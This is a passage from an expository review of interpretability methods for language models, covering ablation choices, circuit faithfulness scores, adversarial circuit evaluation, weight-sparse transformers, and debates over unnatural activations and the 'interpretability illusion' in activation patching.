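Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts, and 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so each of them works against the signal in the intact model and does so less as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of 9% of the range.

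This is good evidence that much of the compensation on this task is normal function. Most of it occurred at doses between 1 and −1, where the altered neurons stay close to values they naturally take. The researchers chose parts that promote or suppress words about truth, though, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. They also repeated the test on the Mary and John circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all as counterweights. The other three may work by a different mechanism.

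Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Changing one or two neurons by natural amounts probably also changes the length of the residual stream much less than ablating a whole head does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separately measures three sources of compensation: heads that stop suppressing the answer, other parts that contribute more to it, and the final normalisation. When the researchers zeroed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, compensation restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other parts contributing more. With twenty or more heads zeroed, this source was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression. Reduced suppression therefore can't account for all the compensation when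 many heads are zeroed.

The same researchers found compensation without removing any heads. They stored the weights of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads with only four bits per number, which made the heads less accurate but left them running. Later parts of the model still made up for some of the loss. They deliberately used a poor rounding method, so the heads' outputs may also have been unusual, but compensation clearly doesn't depend on replacing an activation with zero.

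## Testing a circuit by ablating everything else

To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep its components and connections, ablate the rest of the model, and check whether the behaviour survives. The circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces what the full model does. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues calculated it as

faithfulness = logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated / logit difference of the full model × 100%

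and their circuit scored 87%. A negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because the circuit then favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

The choice of replacement value matters more in this test than when a researcher ablates a single head. With one head ablated, later components still receive mostly normal activations. But testing a circuit with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections means replacing the values on the other 97%, so replacement values make up most of the input to the circuit's components.

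Small errors also add up. Suppose ablating each of 100 components shifts the residual stream by a vector of length 1. The total shift has a length of about 10 if the directions are unrelated, and 100 if they are all the same. Zero ablation may produce a shift closer to 100 when the constant parts of the outputs it removes point in similar directions. Mean ablation usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation amplifies what the circuit writes. Resampling keeps activations at a more normal length, but nearly all the connections carry information about a different input.

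### How the details change the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices in such a test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

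Ablating components and ablating connections can give very different results. Ablating a head changes its input to every later component, while ablating a connection changes its input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. This left all the connections between the circuit's heads intact, including those they hadn't included in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated these extra connections too, the average score rose to nearly 150%, so on balance the extra connections probably work against the correct name.

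They also varied other details of the original test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Falls, though clearly only for whole heads |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Falls |
| Average over more prompts to compute the means | Rises |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises |

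The last change can alter the score substantially. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. But the circuit scores 200% on the first prompt and 80% on the second, so averaging the per-prompt scores gives 140%.

Scores on individual prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The extreme scores probably come from prompts where the full model barely prefers either name, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The wide middle range is more worrying because it means the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the prompts. The circuit also did consistently better when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

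Miller and colleagues found similar problems with a circuit that a small four-layer model uses to predict the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. In the original test, which resampled whole heads, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. If the test had ablated connections instead of heads, the circuit would have looked much worse with resampled activations and better with mean activations. The score also dropped sharply when the test used the token positions given in the circuit's description.

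A third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablating the entire model gives an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the entire model gives 0%, because the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the model names that sport. Accuracy was also 0% when everything outside the circuit was resampled, so information about the sport must also reach the output by other routes. This doesn't contradict the researchers who found the circuit, since they were trying to find where the model recalls the fact, not list every connection.

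Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle which circuit is correct. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights. In one Tracr model, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, one connection carries only token positions. Positions are the same on every input, so the circuit must include this connection under zero ablation but can omit it under resampling. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and then tested three search methods based on resampling, which seemed to do badly. All three found the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling and made every method search over connections. This illustrates their argument that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

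A circuit's size depends on the faithfulness score it has to reach. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a standard model with one trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input. On the Mary and John task, both models needed equally large circuits to reach 80% or 85% faithfulness. To reach 95%, the standard model needed 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000. The study treats anything below 85% as too poor to count as a circuit, so the original score of 87% would only just pass. The replacement value also affects size. Li and Janson found that optimal ablation gave smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods.

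### Worst-case inputs

An average can hide a small group of inputs on which a circuit fails completely. To look for such inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested the Mary and John circuit, the Python documentation circuit, and a GPT-2 small circuit for predicting a later year. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 sources of resampled activations, making a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the two give every token the same probability.

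| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst pairs for the Mary and John circuit often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic objects. Their data included only eight objects, so others could be just as bad. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs took their resampled activations from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when the original function had no such parameter.

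The later-year circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the full model's. Those cases are also easy to explain. If the war in the prompt began in 1794, only a few two-digit endings are possible, but the resampled activations come from a prompt with a year ending in 01, which allows almost all of them.

The averages may be more surprising than the worst cases. A divergence of 5.15 means that, on a geometric average, the circuit gives the tokens the model expects about 170 times less probability than the model does. The circuit can still have a faithfulness of 87% because that test's logit difference compares only two names, while the divergence covers every token. The resampled activations could also come from a sentence about a different object and place, which the original data didn't allow, so some of the divergence may come from losing information that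 the circuit was never meant to carry.

Sampling can't find the true worst case, but it can put an upper bound on how common bad cases are. With 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs, so the researchers cautiously count them as 1,000 samples.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

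Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

Researchers at OpenAI wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is much smaller than an attention head. It may be one neuron, or one number that a layer reads from the residual stream. The search gives every node a score, keeps the nodes with positive scores, and freezes the others at their mean activation over the training data. It adjusts the scores to reduce both the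 loss and the number of nodes kept. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

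Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were necessary. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on the task. Their most convincing evidence came from testing the complete model, without ablation. One circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

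In an appendix, Gao and colleagues respond to Redwood's objections to mean ablation. They argue that putting a model in an unusual state should hurt a circuit much more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also prefer mean ablation to matched-prompt patching, which gave better scores but less complete circuits. For example, in one task the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

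They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, just replacing the mean activations with ones from random training inputs made the test much harder to pass.

Their argument about unusual states is reasonable for a circuit that someone proposes in advance. It is much weaker when a search tries a huge number of circuits and keeps the best one, because the search can find the rare cases in which an unusual state helps.

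### Evidence that the circuits are unfaithful

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on a third. At the same loss, zero ablation gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation in all but one comparison, so Drori used zero ablation for the rest of the project.

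The search also found a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn. Drori's task was to predict "is" after a sentence about a male character and "when" after one about a female character, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit with about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The nonsense task needed more nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few.

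Even for sensible tasks, the circuits didn't always work the way the full model did. One head attends strongly to the character's name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. It can still pick up the name in the circuit because its only remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. Another node is negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model.

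Drori also tested whether the circuits would generalise. The prompts for this search always paired a man with a woman, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first person's gender or choose the opposite of the second person's. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model scored 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

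Normalisation may cause part of the problem. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the final residual stream has a length of 50. If a search keeps one of these nodes and ablates enough of the network to shrink the stream to a length of 5, that node has as much influence on the output as all ten did before. When Drori held the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one. Drori notes that luck in choosing the search settings might explain the difference.

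The evidence against the original circuits is indirect, because Drori's own circuits came mostly from zero ablation. Drori says that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". In the post, Drori criticises the search method but takes no position on whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

A comment under the post appears to come from one of the original researchers, since it refers to "our experiments". The commenter was surprised that zero ablation had produced smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. They praised the demonstration that nodes and attention patterns behave differently in the circuits, but didn't defend the faithfulness of the original circuits.

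*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and one of Drori's. It found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. A model can therefore have understandable parts even if a search combines them incorrectly.

### How a search can build a circuit out of ablations

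A small example shows how a search can go wrong. Three nodes add to a score, and the model answers "he" if the total is positive and "she" if it is negative. Let g be +1 after a male name and −1 after a female name, with both equally common. Node A writes 2g, node B writes 3g and node C writes −3g. Each node's mean is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. After a male name, the possible results include these:

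| Nodes left on | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | he |
| B | 3 | he |
| A and C | −1 | she |
| B and C | 0 | no preference |

In the full model, B and C cancel out, and the answer comes from A. But a search for the smallest circuit with the lowest loss will keep B and ablate A and C. This circuit also passes Gao and colleagues' second check, the necessity test, because ablating B alone leaves A and C, which give the wrong answer. The check therefore can't rule out this kind of error.

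If the model had only B and C, it would have no preference between the answers, and ablating C would create a preference. This may be how the search solved the nonsense task. A network with 100 nodes has more than 10³⁰ subsets of nodes, so choosing which nodes to ablate can work like a form of training. Drori cites earlier studies in which such selection gave good results on image tasks even in networks with random weights.

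Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on methods for splitting a model's weights into simple parts, had seen similar cancellation and proposed a stricter test:

1. Choose the nodes to keep.
2. Run a second search, the adversary, which decides which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave on. Its aim is to make the loss as high as possible.
3. Accept the circuit only if the loss stays low.

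In the example, a circuit containing only A or only B fails, because the adversary can ablate the other and leave C on. The smallest circuit that passes is A and B together, which gives the right answer whether C is on or off. The test therefore tends to give larger circuits. It is debatable whether B belongs in an explanation of how the model chooses a pronoun, but including it at least shows that A depends on B to cancel C.

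The commenter's team also limits the adversary to one choice for a whole batch of inputs. If it could choose separately for every input, it might exploit random noise and break a faithful circuit.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses adversarial ablations of this kind on a language model with about 67 million parameters. *Attribution Based Parameter Decomposition* explains that it also helps to test partial ablations, because if none of them changes the output, the choice of what to ablate can't be doing any of the computation. Nobody seems to have used adversarial ablation yet to check whether weight-sparse models have smaller circuits, though Drori recommends repeating that comparison with a search that measures faithfulness better.

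### Circuits that every task needs

A faithful circuit may still reveal little about a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether the same circuit recurs across examples of a task, and whether it matters more to that task than to others. It covered six tasks, including addition, science questions and the Mary and John task, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

The researchers used two fast methods, called EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each unit affects the answer. They took the top 10% of units for each example, and defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then ablated the circuit itself, leaving the rest of the model alone, and calculated

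specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

Their main experiments used zero ablation. They repeated them with mean ablation, averaging over altered prompts from the task they were testing.

| Units and method | Typical share of an example's units found in the task's circuit | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
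|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. On most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type, so the circuit would pass a necessity test. But ablating another task's circuit usually did about as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

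Zero ablation could have caused the lack of specificity by removing constants that every task needs. Mean ablation keeps those constants, and the findings held. For heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Missing constants are therefore an unlikely explanation, though both methods could still disrupt the model in other ways.

The choice of search method made more difference. Of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either method's circuit for the same task, only 23% appeared in both. By the same measure, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

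The researchers also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. On the Mary and John task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Part of this drop could come from breaking the model, but it is plausible that, as the researchers suggest, the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

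## When unusual activations change the explanation

An intervention can change a model's answer as a hypothesis predicts even when the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in the residual stream encodes whether a character is a man or a woman. They patch that direction from a sentence about a king into one about a queen, and the model switches from "she" to "he". If no input ever produces the patched activation, the switch may depend on a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use to choose pronouns.

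Grant and colleagues try to work out when unnatural activations cause this problem and when they are harmless. They first show how easily a swap produces an unnatural activation.

### Why swaps leave the natural range

In the earlier example of a disc of radius r centred on zero, replacing the rightmost point's vertical coordinate with the topmost point's gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

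The general theorem says that swaps never leave a set of activations if, and only if, the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If it does, a swap only produces another of those combinations. The other half of the proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that swaps never leave the set.
2. Choose any values t₁, t₂, …, t_d, each of which occurs at its own coordinate in some natural activation.
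3. Start from an activation whose first coordinate is t₁. Patch in t₂ from an activation that has it, then t₃, and so on.
4. No swap leaves the set, so the final point (t₁, t₂, …, t_d) must belong to it.

The disc fails because it contains points whose first coordinate is r and points whose second coordinate is r, but not the point (r, r). An axis-aligned box passes, and so does the set containing only its corners.

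Every swap therefore stays in the set only when the parts of an activation vary independently, and in trained networks they usually don't. But the theorem shows only that some swap will leave the set. In the disc, a swap between two points whose coordinates are all smaller than about 0.7r in magnitude always stays inside. The theorem therefore doesn't show how far a typical intervention moves from the set.

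### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations on two kinds of input. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. They tested both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find one or more directions that carry some variable, so that swapping their values between two inputs changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. They tested DAS on a Llama-based model doing a task about prices.

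The simplest measure of how far an ablated activation is from natural ones is L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two activations. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. In the toy model where a is always 9 or 11, zero ablation puts a at a distance of 9 from the nearest natural value, and mean ablation puts it at a distance of 1.

Earth mover's distance compares two whole sets of activations. If each set is a pile of earth, it is the smallest average distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. If a researcher fixes a at 9, every value is natural, so the L2 distance to the nearest natural value is zero. But half of the natural values are 11, so half of the earth must move by 2, and the earth mover's distance is 1.

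Two samples of natural activations will differ slightly by chance, so Grant and colleagues subtracted the distance between natural samples as a baseline. All three methods moved activations further than this baseline. The distances depend on the scale of each layer's activations, which varies, so they don't show which method moves activations furthest from natural ones. The researchers also noticed that earth mover's distance didn't always match how far apart natural and altered activations looked in a plot.

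The more basic limitation is that a distance takes no account of what later layers do with the difference.

### Departures that later layers ignore

Some changes to an activation disappear at the next step. In a talk about the work, Grant and colleagues use a layer that computes two numbers from the inputs x and y:

first output = x − y

second output = 2x − 2y

Adding the same number to both x and y changes neither output, whether that number is 1 or a million. Changes that leave the outputs the same make up the layer's null space. Anyone interested only in the outputs can ignore these changes, however far they move the activation.

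A similar thing happens with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Changing such a unit's input from −1 to −5 does not change its output.

A departure can also be harmless in a direction the model uses, if later layers respond only to which side of a boundary the activation is on. Suppose b is 1 whenever a is low and 5 whenever a is high, and later layers depend only on the sign of b. Patching b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a combination that never occurs without patching, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues argue that researchers can usually ignore this kind of divergence because the exact values don't matter to the computation.

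Whether a departure from normal activations is harmless also depends on the claim being made. In the example with x and y, the change leaves both outputs the same but alters what each input contributes to them, so it could mislead someone studying those contributions. Grant and colleagues also distinguish between finding a pathway the network could use to produce a behaviour and finding the one it actually uses. An unnatural activation can be good evidence for the first, weaker claim, since it shows that the network can produce the behaviour that way.

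### A unit that no natural input switches on

Grant and colleagues define a hidden pathway as any part of a network that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. Their example is a small network that takes an activation with four coordinates, h₁ to h₄, and feeds it to three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

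unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. The network outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is zero. Each class has only two natural activations, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2 below.

A researcher turns B into A by adding the difference between the class averages. The average is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for B, so the difference is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

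| Activation | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after patching | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after patching | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

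The patch flips both B activations to "A". For B1, the flip comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. A researcher who saw only the answer would wrongly think that the patch had triggered the network's normal way of recognising A.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating a hidden pathway. This is true for B1 but not for B2. B2 flips because of unit 1, which is an ordinary part of how the network recognises class A. The unit also recognises A1, and its value is 0.25 for both A1 and the patched B2. The patched B2 is still unusual, because part of unit 1's input comes from h₄, which is always zero in class A.

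To confirm their explanation, Grant and colleagues project the patched activations onto the convex hull of class A, the smallest shape without gaps or dents that contains all of the class's activations. Since class A has only A1 and A2, its hull is the straight line between them. Both patched activations move to the midpoint of this line, where the score is 0, and the flips disappear.

This doesn't isolate the hidden pathway, because the projection also removes the flip that didn't use that pathway. The midpoint is the average of class A, but the network doesn't classify it as A. It is the only point on the line without a positive score, and the projection happened to land on it. The convex hull also includes states that aren't natural, because the network produces only the two ends of the line. As with mean ablation in the toy model, where 10 lies between 9 and 11, the network may never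 produce a point that lies between natural activations.

A more direct test is to hold unit 3 at zero, its value on every natural activation. The score of the patched B1 then falls from 0.5 to 0, while the score of the patched B2 stays at 0.25, so only B1's flip depends on the hidden pathway.

### Changes that show only in another context

An intervention may also leave a network in a state that looks fine until something else changes. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the small network with a third answer, C, and a context value c that comes from elsewhere in the input:

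score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

score for B = 0.25

score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

For the patched B1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero. The scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. The network breaks ties in favour of the earlier answer, so it picks A if c is at most 0.75 and C if c is higher.

On natural activations, unit 3 is zero and C's score is only c − 1. C has to beat B's 0.25, so it wins only when c is above 1.25. Grant and colleagues say that C can't win naturally while c is below 1, but that is only the point where its score turns positive. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network gives an answer that no natural activation would give. A researcher who tested the patch only with c below 0.75 would see it working as intended. The patched B2 doesn't have this problem, because its unit 3 is zero and C still wins only when c is above 1.25.

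Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any departure outside the null space and try each intervention in a range of contexts. These steps make unexpected effects less likely but can't rule them out, because nobody can test an intervention in every context.

### Training a search to stay close

DAS looks for whatever directions produce the right answers, and nothing in its training discourages unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the combination of values that the patched activation is supposed to have, and average them into a target. The penalty is

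½ × squared L2 distance from the target − ½ × cosine similarity to the target

where cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They multiply this by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. On the price task, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance and left accuracy the same or perhaps slightly better. Accuracy here is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

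They also made a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions carrying the variables, and tested it on artificial data. Each activation had two meaningful coordinates and 16 of random noise, and a small network sorted the activations into ten classes. Training with the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7% without the penalty and 99.9% with it.

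The ordinary search already worked almost perfectly on this data, so reducing the distance could improve accuracy only slightly. The penalty did improve accuracy on a harder test, which involved learning directions from four tightly spaced classes and applying them to four widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Over 30 training runs, accuracy on the other classes tended to fall by about 0.34 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in earth mover's distance. Those runs used three different training methods, so something other than distance may explain part of the relationship.

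The penalty shrinks both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They have tested the version for individual variables only in very simple settings. This version also requires natural examples of each combination of values. The price data contained few of these, so the researchers had to generate an extra input for every swap.

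Using an average as the target could also cause trouble. In the four-coordinate example, the target for class A would be [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which the network doesn't classify as A. In the artificial data, each class formed a single cluster, so its average was typical of the class. Activations in a language model may not form single clusters like this.

### A patch that borrows its effect

In the four-coordinate example, the researcher chose the patch with a simple formula. A search is less constrained and can combine two unrelated parts into a misleading direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023; conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

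The effect is easiest to produce inside an MLP. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix maps their activations to a 768-dimensional output. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on anything later in the model. Activations will still vary with the input along some of these dimensions, because they depend on the whole residual stream.

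Makelov and colleagues combine two directions at right angles, both of length 1. Moving along the disconnected direction has no effect on the output, but its value differs between the two prompts. The dormant direction has the same value on both prompts, but would change the answer if something moved it. The misleading direction is their sum, scaled to length 1:

v = (disconnected + dormant) / √2

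Suppose the two prompts differ by D along the disconnected direction. Patching from one to the other along v then works as follows:

1. The prompts differ by D/√2 along v, all of it due to the disconnected direction.
2. The patch moves the activation by D/√2 along v.
3. Because v contains both directions equally, the activation moves by D/2 along each of them.
4. The movement along the disconnected direction has no effect. The movement along the dormant direction changes the answer.

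Patching either direction alone would do nothing. The disconnected one has no influence, and the dormant one has no difference to transfer.

For example, suppose a network has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should after a successful patch, even though the third unit still has its value for an input of 1.

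### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the Mary and John task. GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name partly by using a signal for whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal to the residual stream, and the name movers read it in later layers. They used DAS to search for a direction carrying the signal in the layer 8 MLP, and for another in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between prompts with the two names in opposite order.

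| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A 100% fall in the logit difference would leave the model with no preference between the names. In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP, patching the single direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output on its own. Replacing the whole MLP activation with the one from the other prompt slightly strengthens the original answer. If the MLP normally passed on the position signal, this patch should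 have had at least some of the single direction's effect.

They also tried an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of a normal size. DAS found a direction there with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

They expect the same thing wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP can read the passing signal, which provides the disconnected direction, and its output matrix can write almost anything to the stream, which provides the dormant one. The residual stream is safer to search because everything that later layers receive at that position passes through it, so a signal cannot bypass the patch.

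Their other experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer to swap the answers. Patching along these directions often swapped them, but the effect vanished when the disconnected part was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that any such patch has an equivalent small edit to the MLP's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could successfully edit a fact in layers where it didn't seem to be stored.

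### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network really spreads information over many units, and that a good method should find them.

They argue that the test would reject even a direction that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to their calculation, patching along this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit looks illusory too.

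That result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula needs a length of 1. With the vector rescaled, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes. The reply says in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes the illusion. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling. This network has a single output, so only one direction affects that output, and patching along that direction always gives the full answer. The example therefore can't show whether the test works.

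The example still supports the broader point that finding a large disconnected part isn't enough to call a direction an illusion. Natural activations in this network run from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5), so they vary along the first unit even though it is disconnected. A direction can follow this variation exactly and still have a large disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since their own study of another model flipped around 85%. The fall in logit difference can exaggerate small effects. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of one name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%. In the facts experiment, each direction was fitted to a single pair and would probably not work on any other. Makelov and colleagues answer the first complaint by saying that several heads share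 the position signal, so one component shouldn't be able to flip many answers alone. Their conference version, which Geiger co-wrote, adds that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

The two groups largely agree on what happens inside GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70% of answers with patches to the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% with patches to that layer's MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The groups disagree mostly about what a successful patch shows. Patching the MLP direction shows that the model's answer can be changed that way, but not that the model normally uses the MLP to track name position. The failed patch of the whole MLP is good evidence that it doesn't.

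The same facts could also be described by saying that the MLP contains two real signals whose effects normally cancel, a possibility Makelov and colleagues discuss. In the three-unit network, the sum and the difference of the first two units both vary with the input, and each would affect the output if the other stayed fixed. On natural inputs the two are equal and their effects cancel, as a and b do in the toy model with output a − b. Patching along the sum alone breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues find this description implausible as a general account, since nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

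### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

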